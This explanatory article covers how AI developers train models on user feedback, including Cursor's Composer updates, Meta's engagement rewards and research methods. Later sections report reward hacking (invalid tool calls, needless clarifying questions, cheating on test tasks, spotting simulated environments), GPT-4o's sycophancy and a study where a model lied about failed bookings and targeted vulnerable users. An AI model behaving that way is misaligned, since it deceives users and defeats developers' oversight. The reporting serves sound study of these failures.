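Text contains much more information than users' reactions to it, up to about one bit per token. Suppose a developer collects 5 billion tokens of user interactions, each 10,000 tokens long. At one bit per reaction, the reactions contain about 500,000 bits, while the text contains up to 5 billion. Thinking Machines cites research showing that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter. By this rough measure, storing the reactions would take about 250,000 parameters, and memorising the text would take up to 2.5 billion. An adapter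 is therefore better suited to learning which behaviour users prefer than to absorbing everything they write. When the data exceeded an adapter's capacity in the experiments, the adapter kept learning, but less efficiently than the full model did.

Training an adapter takes about two thirds of the arithmetic of full training because it skips one of the three calculations, the gradient for each original weight. This reduces the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token to slightly more than 4. Adapters save even more memory. Full training stores gradients and running averages for every weight and usually needs about ten times as many chips as running the model, while training an adapter needs only slightly more than running it.

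One server can also keep many adapters in memory and apply a different one to each customer's request. A company could have an adapter trained on its own code. Removing that adapter would restore the original model exactly.

### Updating all the weights

Cursor's frequent updates to Composer change all of the model's weights. Jackson and colleagues tested updates to Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. With the updated version, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses took 10.3 per cent less time. The improvements are useful but small, and the researchers give no margins of error.

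The cost of such an update depends on how many tokens the company trains on. Composer 2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, as it did Composer 2. Suppose that the original pretraining used 15 trillion tokens and that each update uses 5 billion tokens of feedback. By the 6ND rule,

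pretraining = 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP

one update = 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 9.6 × 10^20 FLOP

One update takes 1/3,000 of the pretraining compute. On chips like those used for DeepSeek-V3, at 25 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, an update would take about 1,080 chip-hours and cost about $2,200. Finishing it within an hour would require more than a thousand chips.

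After 1,000 small updates, the company has used a third as much compute as the original pretraining took, a share that also matters in European rules on modified models. At one update every five hours, this takes about seven months and costs about $2.2 million, not including testing every version, storing users' reactions and paying staff.

The least certain assumption is the 5 billion tokens per update, because Cursor says only that it collects "billions". With 1 billion tokens per update, the updates would take almost three years to reach a third of the pretraining compute, and with 10 billion, about three and a half months. The number of active parameters affects the price but not the ratio, since it appears in both calculations. All these figures assume that Cursor trains once on every token it collects and updates the model around the clock, and it may well do neither.

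The company can undo a bad update by going back to an earlier checkpoint, but it then loses everything the model learned afterwards. Removing one user's contribution is harder, because every later update started from weights that contribution had helped to change. The company would have to return to a checkpoint from before the contribution and repeat the later training without it.

### Designs that learn while running

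The four methods above use separate software to store experience or train the model. Some researchers instead want the model to produce its own training material, or to change its weights as it reads.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach with SEAL, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Given a passage, the model writes a list of facts that follow from it, and the software trains an adapter on the list. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to write more useful lists. The reward depends on how well the updated model answers questions about the passage without the passage in its prompt.

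In tests of SEAL, a 7-billion-parameter model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly before training on the passage. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5 per cent, while training on the passage and SEAL's lists raised it to 47.0 per cent. So if a developer trained a model only on the message that corrected the function name, the model might learn almost nothing. It would need the same fact in many forms, such as examples of code that uses the new name.

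Each trial update took 30 to 45 seconds, because the software had to train and test a model to score a single list. The main experiment ran two rounds, each with 50 passages and five lists per passage, for a total of 500 trials, which would take about four to six hours if run one after another. Performance on earlier passages also declined as the model learned new ones. The model could already understand these passages when they were in its context, so a database would be simpler for a few documents that users can look up.

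Test-time training makes a model learn from each document while reading it. Long documents slow down a standard transformer because it compares each token with all earlier ones. The model in Tandon, Dalal and colleagues' *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) looks back only about 8,000 tokens. To retain what came before, it adjusts some of its weights after every 1,000 tokens so that it would have predicted those tokens better. The adjusted weights are in the last quarter of the network, next to fixed weights that preserve what the model learned in its original training. Ordinary training minimises the loss of a model that stays fixed, which prepares it poorly for learning this way. This model's original training therefore minimises the loss after the adjustments.

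With 3 billion parameters and a text of 128,000 tokens, this model had a lower loss than a standard transformer and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it found a password hidden in a text of that length only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for the standard transformer. The changed weights keep the general patterns of a text but lose many exact details, so a programming assistant built this way might pick up a project's style but forget the name of a function. The method also starts again from the same weights for each new document, so although it improves a model's memory within a task, it doesn't by itself carry anything over to the next user.

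*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google, describes a design called Hope, in which some groups of weights change often and adapt quickly, while others change rarely and retain knowledge for longer. A 1.3-billion-parameter Hope model averaged 58.0 per cent on a set of language and reasoning tests, compared with 53.4 per cent for a standard transformer trained on the same amount of text. The different speeds explain only part of this gap, since removing that component lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by just 0.8 points.

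A test with two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, is more relevant to continual learning. A standard model translated much worse after learning both in sequence than after learning only one. A version with three extra levels of memory eliminated nearly all of this drop. Behrouz and colleagues still write that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general, because a network with limited capacity has to discard something to make room for new information.

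Adding these memory levels to an existing model may be affordable. The researchers converted Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters by training them on another 15 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that takes less compute than one of the hypothetical Composer updates. But all the models in these experiments are small, and nobody knows whether the advantages would hold for a model as large as Composer.

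### Attempts that users have already paid for

In reinforcement learning before release, the developer pays to run the model to produce attempts, most of which have no value except as training material. Learning from users avoids this added expense, because a deployed model makes its attempts for customers who want the results, and the developer would have to pay to run it for them anyway.

Producing a token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter and training on it takes 6, so skipping the first step saves a quarter of the arithmetic. The saving can be larger in practice, because producing text often leaves chips partly idle. The $9,900 weight-training run in Li and colleagues' comparison took 154 hours, including 48 in which the model attempted tasks and eight spent creating and filtering those tasks. A developer whose users supplied both the tasks and the attempts could have skipped these 56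 hours, or 36 per cent of the cost.

For the hypothetical Composer update, producing all 5 billion tokens would take 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP. At 5 per cent utilisation, the low end of Denain and Wu's main range for reinforcement learning, that would cost about $3,600, compared with $2,200 for the training. The $3,600 is a high estimate, because many of the tokens in a coding session are existing code that the model only reads. Still, it suggests that free attempts could save a company more than a quarter of the cost.

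### What data from real use lacks

Before release, a developer can have a model repeat the same task as often as they like. In Thinking Machines' experiments, the model tried each mathematics problem 32 times, and the software subtracted the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. If 24 of the 32 attempts were right, the average was 0.75, so a right answer counted as +0.25 and a wrong one as −0.75. The model learned mainly from differences between good and bad attempts at the same problem.

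A user normally asks for something once. If she accepts the answer, the developer can't tell whether the model did unusually well or the task was easy. The developer can compare the result with the average for other users, but their tasks vary in difficulty, which adds noise to the reward. Running her request 31 more times would remove some of this noise, but the developer would have to pay for those attempts and wouldn't know how she would have reacted to them.

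Jackson and colleagues write that their training signal is noisy and that progress requires large batches, meaning many interactions for each change to the weights. Large batches could be a problem for adapters. In one of Thinking Machines' supervised-finetuning experiments, adapters did worse than full training when batches were large, and raising the adapters' rank did not help. It is unclear whether the same would happen when training on user feedback.

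A small company may not have enough users to tell whether an update worked. Suppose that users keep 80 per cent of a model's edits and an update raises this to 81.8 per cent, a relative increase of 2.28 per cent. A standard statistical test would need more than 7,000 edits from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Cursor can collect that many quickly, but an assistant with a few hundred users might need months.

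User feedback is a less reliable signal than the known answer to a mathematics problem, because a programmer may keep an edit that contains a mistake or delete a correct one when her plans change. It can also take time. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour because most interactions are short, but Jackson and colleagues expect users to let future models work for several hours before checking the result. Users would then react less often, but each reaction would be to a finished piece of work and might be clearer.

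Finally, the most useful interactions may contain private data, such as a company's unpublished code. Users pay for the model's attempts, but that doesn't give the developer permission to train on them. Li and colleagues warn that even their method, which doesn't change the weights, stores real interactions that may include sensitive information. A developer can at least delete those records or keep them separate for each customer. With a full-weight update, one customer's information can influence the model that every customer uses. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, and it could build them by training a separate adapter for each. A company that refuses to let its code train a shared model might accept an adapter that only its own staff can use, but that adapter would have to learn from the company's feedback alone.

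## Turning user reactions into training updates

A user who deletes an edit or types "that's not what I asked for" has judged the model's work. Before training software can use that judgement, the developer has to turn it into a reward, a pair of better and worse answers, or a set of probabilities for the model to imitate. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this on small models, and Cursor and Meta have done it in widely used products.

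### What each reaction measures

| Signal | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | a deliberate judgement of one response | the opinions of everyone who doesn't bother |
| Accepted suggestion | the user wanted the text at that moment | whether the code works |
| Edit that stays in the code | the edit survived the user's later work | hidden mistakes, and good edits deleted for other reasons |
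| Follow-up message | what the user wanted changed, in words | users who give up, and users who are wrong |
| Error text from tools | whether a command or program ran | whether it did what the user wanted |
| Return visits | whether the product was worth coming back to | which response deserves the credit |

Deliberate ratings are easy to interpret but rare. Han, Chen and colleagues report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1 per cent of its messages. The hearts were concentrated in areas such as recommendations, personal writing and emotional bonding with the AI, and users often gave one as they said goodbye. A model trained on hearts will therefore learn little about other kinds of task, such as fixing a spreadsheet.

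Han and colleagues also found that ratings on a user's first day predicted whether the user would still be active in the second week. When the share of messages with a heart was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8 per cent higher, which is equivalent to a rise in the chance of staying from 50 to 52 per cent. The link was weaker for thumbs-up ratings, at 5 per cent.

Written replies are much more common. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In 26.5 per cent of messages, the user tried again with a correction or clarification, while only 1.3 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83 per cent were corrections or clarifications. Some of these users were clarifying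 their own unclear requests rather than complaining about the model.

### Rewriting the answer after a correction

Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. In its first version, user-guided rewrites, the model reads the user's follow-up and rewrites its answer, for example by adding statistics the user asked for. The software pairs the two answers and treats the rewrite as the better one. A separate reward model, which predicts how people would rate an answer, scores both, and the software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower.

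A language model also summarises each user's past conversations in a short "persona", which might mention that she likes step-by-step explanations in mathematics. The persona goes into the prompt during training. Training then minimises

loss = ln(1 + e^(−β × margin))

margin = ln(π(better) ÷ π₀(better)) − ln(π(worse) ÷ π₀(worse))

where π is the probability that the current model gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training, and β is a constant. The margin starts at zero, which gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

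The second version, persona-based rewards, covers requests with no follow-up. The model writes 64 answers, the reward model scores them using the persona, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the pair. This method uses what is known about the person but not her reaction to any particular answer, and the developer has to pay to generate all 64 answers.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways. They then took the last five conversations of 100 other WildChat users and had OpenAI's o3 model judge whether each user would prefer the new answer or ChatGPT's original one.

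| Training | Answers preferred to ChatGPT's |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the follow-up | 46.3% |
| Rewards without a persona | 47.9% |
| Persona-based rewards | 51.3% |
| User-guided rewrites | 52.0% |

Rewrites that ignored the user's follow-up message produced 13.8 of the 19.5 percentage points gained, so using the follow-up added only 5.7. The quality filter mattered more, because real conversations contain poor prompts, harmful requests and contradictory feedback. Without the filter, user-guided rewrites gained only 2.5 points. The method therefore depends on a reward model's scores, which limits how much users can teach it beyond what the reward model already scores highly.

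Ten volunteers compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and they preferred the trained models to the original Llama in 73 and 74 per cent of cases. This confirms that the training helped, but not that the users' feedback was responsible, because the volunteers did not judge the versions trained without that feedback.

The experiment also differs from real deployment. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers replaced its answers with ones from Llama, so each correction was originally a reaction to a different answer. They expect major gains from running the method live, with users responding to the model being trained, but they tested it only on fixed data.

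A separate test on mathematics used simulated users who pointed out which step of a solution looked wrong without correcting it. Training on 10,000 such conversations raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. But the simulated users knew where to look because human experts had already marked the errors, while a student who needs help with a proof often doesn't know which step is wrong.

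### Treating the next message as hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs neither a reward model nor a rewritten answer. It relies on the model's existing ability to understand a complaint. The software shows the model the original conversation again, this time with the user's next message included as a hint, and measures how the hint changes the probability of each token the model had written:

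advantage of a token = ln(probability with the hint ÷ probability without it)

Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for one word. When the complaint is added to the model's context, the probability of a comma after "YES" might fall from 0.6 to 0.1. The comma's advantage is ln(0.1 ÷ 0.6), or about −1.8, and training makes it less likely next time. The word "YES" keeps roughly the same probability, so training barely changes it. A single reward for the whole answer would have penalised the correct "YES" along with the rest.

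This is a form of distillation in which the model is trained to answer without the hint as it would with it. The software only has to process the existing answer once more, and generates no new text. If the next message is unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the advantages are close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing. That is useful because about 40 per cent of the user messages in WildChat were new requests.

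Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that other researchers had selected because they contained feedback. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 random conversations.

| Test for Qwen3-8B | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (instructions software can check) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
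| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but nothing got much worse with random conversations. Results for the other models were mixed. Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on mathematics and coding. The two versions of Olmo 3 7B gained less than two points on every test. The researchers think the method works best when a model is already good at interpreting feedback.

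Here too, the answers in the training data came from older OpenAI models. Imitating those answers lowered Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the improvement came from the users' replies or from how the model interpreted them.

The method can also adapt a model to one person. In a summarising task, Qwen3-4B learned to write for a simulated user who liked concise, casual answers. After 50 interactions, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's preference after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its behaviour. But the same language model played the user and judged the results, and its feedback was presumably more consistent than a person's would be. The method also has no way to distinguish helpful corrections from attempts to make the model misbehave.

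### Writing down lessons before training

One reply is often a poor guide to what the model should do in general. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, a project at Microsoft Research, have the model look for lessons across many attempts first. It reads transcripts one after another and adds one or two general rules or strategies to a growing list. A second stage trains the list into the weights by minimising, at each position in the model's own answers,

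Σ p_student(token) × ln(p_student(token) ÷ p_teacher(token))

The teacher is a frozen copy of the model with the lessons in its context, and the student is the model without them. The sum is zero when the student behaves the same way as the teacher. The developer then deploys the student, collects new transcripts and repeats both stages. The method needs the text that users' systems send back, such as error messages, but it doesn't need rewards or access to those systems.

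The researchers tested this on two puzzle games whose rules the model had to discover. In Sokoban, where the player pushes a box onto a target, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.5 per cent of the puzzles without experience. It solved 7.8 per cent after training on raw transcripts and 21.4 per cent after training on the extracted lessons. When it was given the lessons in its context without training on them, it solved 18.2 per cent.

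In Frozen Lake, a game where the player has to avoid holes in the ice, a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned more from its own experience than from that of a 4-billion-parameter model that played better. Its score rose from 7.3 per cent to 31.1 per cent after training on its own lessons, but only to 22.7 per cent after training on the larger model's. The researchers suggest that the larger model's strategies were too difficult for the smaller one.

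These games are tiny, with a single box or a grid of nine squares, yet a round of training used 1,280 or 6,400 attempts. No users took part. The games also have fixed rules, so a lesson from one attempt is true in the next, whereas users' preferences and workplaces differ. For example, this method could store the corrected function name from earlier, but that name would be wrong for a programmer at another company.

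### Reusing scarce feedback

A company with few users may want to train on each interaction more than once. CLaaS (continual learning as a service) does this by keeping recent interactions in a replay buffer. While one chip serves users, a second chip draws random batches from the buffer, trains an adapter on them and sends the updated adapter to the first.

The stored answers gradually become off-policy, since an older version of the model wrote them. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaaS*, correct for this with a standard formula:

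ratio = probability of the token now ÷ probability when the model wrote it

objective = the smaller of ratio × advantage and limited ratio × advantage

The limited ratio stays within a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Once a good token is 20 per cent more likely than it was originally, the stored example stops raising its probability.

In the test, Qwen3-8B had to obey a set of rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. Across 100 scenarios, the untrained model succeeded 27.2 per cent of the time. Putting past examples in its context gave 24.1 per cent, and two conventional reinforcement learning methods gave 43.9 and 49.0 per cent. Self-distillation, which is closely related to the hindsight method, reached 75.2 per cent. On scenarios the model had not yet trained on, self-distillation averaged 61.2 per cent, compared with 28.3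 per cent for examples in context.

With one of the conventional methods, reusing examples improved results when they stayed in the buffer for up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. Training with self-distillation remained stable at 50. The rewards came from software that checked the rules, so the experiment did not test whether repeated training on users' much noisier reactions would work as well.

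### Cursor's production loops

Cursor has enough interactions to use fresh ones. Its Tab feature learns from accepted and rejected suggestions, but a company can also use that signal without changing the main model. As Jain recounts, a programmer who examined GitHub Copilot in 2022 found a small separate model that used 11 facts about the situation, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the last suggestion. If its score was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions, so the decision could draw on everything the model had learned about code. The reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to another place in the code and suggest more, which the simplified version given earlier left out. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* offers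 a similar accept-or-reject loop as open-source software.

Before each release in Composer's five-hour cycle, described earlier, Cursor runs tests that include CursorBench, its own software engineering benchmark. The new weights are hard to move because a full copy takes up about a terabyte. Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, explain their solution in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. Many weights do not change in a single update, so the software sends only the differences, which can be about 20 times smaller than a full copy. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the server pauses for about 30 seconds to load the new weights.

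The gains Cursor reported for Composer 1.5 are modest. If one response in ten had drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, the reported 3.13 per cent fall would mean about one fewer such follow-up per 320 responses. Cursor was also reporting on its own product. Jackson and colleagues don't state how many updates separated the two versions they compared, so readers can't calculate the gain per update.

### Why Cursor wants fresh data in large batches

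Large batches average out much of the noise in users' reactions. Suppose users keep 80 per cent of edits written in one style and 81 per cent of those written in another. With 1,000 edits in each style, chance alone typically shifts the measured difference by about 1.8 percentage points, more than the real difference. With 100,000 edits in each, chance shifts it by only about 0.18 points, because the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of examples.

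Training on old data can also push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Suppose Composer's explanations are too long and users respond better to the shorter ones, so an update shortens them. Training on the same records again would push the explanations to be shorter still, even though they may already be short enough. Only reactions to the new version could show whether they are. Jackson and colleagues give this risk as one reason to keep the data almost entirely on-policy.

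The two requirements conflict because a larger batch takes longer to collect. In simulated training, Cursor accepts slightly outdated data to keep its chips busy, but with real users it waits for fresh data. Cassano calls this "pretty inefficient" because the chips are idle for long periods. The cycle will have to get longer as Composer takes on longer tasks.

Cursor teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulation first, because a strange failure there wastes only some computing time, whereas in a live product it would annoy a customer. Also, if the model were bad, nobody would use it and there would be no feedback to train on. Dzhulgakov calls learning from live users the "cherry on top".

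### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer calls tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example in which the model had written an invalid call, which gave the model a way to avoid bad scores. Cursor keeps its actual rewards secret, but suppose success gets a reward of 1 and failure −1, and the model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task. A genuine attempt averages −0.6, while an invalid call gets no reward because the example is discarded. Training makes genuine attempts less likely, and the probability they lose goes to other outputs, including invalid calls. Composer learned to produce invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and giving them a negative reward.

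In the other case, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it was not penalised for code it didn't write. Asking is right when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, and editing would have dropped sharply without intervention. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward until the rate of editing stabilised.

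The Tab reward has the same structure, since showing nothing earns zero and a rejected suggestion earns a negative reward. This works as intended in Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer for a change and gets an unnecessary question still doesn't have the change.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can contain a mistake. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users react badly when their work isn't done. Those reactions can help developers find the flaw that the model exploited.

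The argument depends on someone learning that users are annoyed. In the first case, the people who received broken calls may well have been annoyed, but Cursor's software discarded their examples before training. In the second, the company found the problem by watching how often the model made edits. If it had watched only whether edits survived, the hack could have looked like progress. Suppose that out of 100 requests, 60 are easy and users keep 95 per cent of the edits, while 40 are risky and users keep half, so 77 per cent of all edits survive. If the model asks a question instead of editing in every risky case, 95 per cent of its edits survive, but users keep only 57 edits instead of 77. Cursor's published results for Composer 1.5 do not include the rate of editing, so readers can't rule out that a little of the improvement came from avoiding risky edits.

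Jackson and colleagues correctly write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", raising it must improve the model. Reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture this. Real users provide evidence that a simulation lacks. For example, a program that only graded finished code might never have penalized the clarifying questions. This evidence is useful only if the developer measures more than the reward. It also can't reveal faults that users don't notice, such as a security hole in code they accept, or faults they enjoy, such as flattery.

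### Practice tasks made from real code

Composer 2.5 got most of its practice from artificial tasks rather than from users. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the company trained it on 25 times as many of these tasks as Composer 2. To make one kind of task, a model removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. Composer must then rebuild the feature, and the tests determine the reward. The tests show clearly within minutes whether the rebuilt feature works, and Cursor can make the tasks harder as Composer improves.

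Composer found ways around these tasks too. In one case, it found a leftover cache file from a program that checks Python code, worked out the file's format and recovered the definition of the function it was supposed to recreate. In another, it decompiled Java files to reconstruct the interface of a software library. Cursor found both cases with automated monitoring tools, so catching cheating does not always require real users. These tricks would do little harm in real use, though. When a customer asks for a new feature, there is no deleted copy to find, and a customer who needs an old interface reconstructed might find the decompiling useful.

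Another weakness of simulated training, according to Cassano, is that Composer can sometimes detect that it is in an artificial environment and then tries tricks it does not use in the real product. Live feedback avoids this mismatch, but its rewards are slower and less certain.

Cursor has also used a method very similar to hindsight learning. When the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, that one mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward. So Cursor inserts a reminder of the available tools at that point, calculates how it changes the model's probabilities, and trains the model to produce the changed probabilities without the reminder. The hint comes from the developer, not a user, but the method shows how an error message can become a precise correction. Cursor attributes the improvement in Composer 2.5 to more training, harder tasks and new methods like this one.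 Its announcement doesn't mention live feedback.

### Slower loops at Meta

Meta has disclosed two other cases. In the first, Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million responses from the Meta AI chatbot to predict which would receive a heart. Responses without one counted as negative examples, including the many good answers that nobody rated. The reward model was still useful for comparing versions of the chatbot. Across ten earlier versions, the average score it gave to responses to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

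They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on three rewards, for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on the hearts reward increased hearts by 9.7 per cent and a larger weight by 28 per cent. At the usual rate of 0.1 per cent, a 28 per cent increase would give a million messages 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. That increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to about one extra heart per 3,600 messages.

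Answers became noticeably more cheerful, while the scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. When training optimized too strongly for heart reactions, the model ended its messages with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave low scores to some proper refusals, since people rarely reward a chatbot for refusing a request. Filtering the data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

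The second case, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), covers a longer period and describes 15 generations of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, all descended from Llama 3.1. Between July 2024 and April 2025, Meta repeatedly collected conversations, trained reward models to estimate engagement, updated the chat model and tested it on users for a week. Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement over the baseline, by up to 8.8 per cent on a measure of breadth and 19.4 per cent on a measure of depth. The share of instructions the model followed rose from 59.2 to 84.8 per cent.

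Meta's gains are larger than Cursor's, although Meta deployed a new model about once every five weeks and Cursor can do so several times a day. This doesn't mean the slower cycle works better, because Meta measured how much people chatted while Cursor measured whether users kept the code, and Meta had nearly ten months to improve on its starting model.

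## Detecting when user feedback teaches the wrong behaviour

Meta's hearts and Cursor's surviving edits both go up when people like what they get, and people sometimes like an answer that is wrong. A user's approval is evidence of benefit only if the user can tell a good answer from a bad one. In terms of probability,

odds of success after approval = odds of success before × P(approval | success) ÷ P(approval | failure)

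If users are as likely to approve a failure as a success, their approval provides no information about which occurred. If they are more likely to approve a failure, approval is evidence of failure.

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested small language models as customer-service agents and found that customers' approval was a useful sign of success in retail tasks but a misleading one in airline tasks. Simulated customers asked for changes to orders or flights, and software then checked the company's database, which the customers could not see. A separate model judged from each customer's last words whether they approved. In retail, customers approved after 50 per cent of successful tasks and 6 per cent of failed ones. For the airline, they approved after 6 per cent of successes and 30 per cent of failures. If a quarter of the tasks succeeded in each case, a task that won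 approval would have a 74 per cent chance of being a success in retail, but only a 6 per cent chance for the airline. These figures are rough because only 34 of the 292 conversations ended in approval. One likely reason for the airline result is that the rules sometimes required the agent to refuse a request, and customers seldom approve of a refusal.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

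The update combined several changes, including fresher data, a different use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on the ratings reward, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

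honest answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w

Training favours the flattering answer once the weight w exceeds one third, so raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 changes which answer it favours. Several small changes could together push w past one third, even if none would do so alone.

It is uncertain how much the ratings were to blame, because OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time. OpenAI still considers the ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, goes further and thinks that using thumbs-up data at all is risky.

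OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good. The model did well on the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings, so the trial rewarded the same thing as training, and a model that had learned to earn approval through flattery would pass easily. None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy.

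Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each model before its release, said that this model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the positive figures and released the model because users had liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. This partly supports the argument by Cursor's researchers that real users expose bad training. Wide use revealed the fault within days, but OpenAI had first trusted a smaller group's approval. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

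### Manipulating only the users who reward it

GPT-4o's flattery was noticeable because so many people encountered it, but harm that reaches only a few users is harder to find. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced such harm in a simulation.

The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and supplied the feedback. Each round of training made the best-rated responses more likely and the worst-rated ones less likely. The updated model produced the conversations for the next round. They used four settings: therapy-style conversations, ticket bookings, advice on whether to try something harmful, and political questions.

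In the booking setting, the tool failed, but users could not see this. They gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of the trip. This worked even on users who were not especially gullible, because they could not check whether the booking had gone through.

In the therapy setting, some users wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2 per cent of users did this, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It distinguished these users by background information in its context, and the effect persisted when that information did not describe them as gullible.

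The model treated the two groups differently because doing so earned the highest reward. Encouraging every user would have lost it the approval of the 98 per cent who wanted sensible advice, and encouraging nobody would have lost it the extra approval from the rest.

If the model gives harmful advice in 80 per cent of its conversations with the 2 per cent of users who are vulnerable, that makes 1.6 per cent of all conversations. Someone who reads 50 at random has a 45 per cent chance of finding none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much either. Scores often stayed the same after training, and when 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, they were no different from the original model's. When the researchers let the model write out its reasoning, the reasoning usually justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

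Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, the first of which was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75 per cent of the data. It improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, however, so a developer relying on those tests could have become more confident in a model that was still harmful.

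The second was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

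The experiment involved no real people, and the researchers describe the feedback in the advice setting as unrealistic. They argue that a small minority of users who reward bad advice is enough to cause the problem. That seems plausible, but the experiment cannot show how many users would do this or how well a model could recognise them.

### A follow-up with more models

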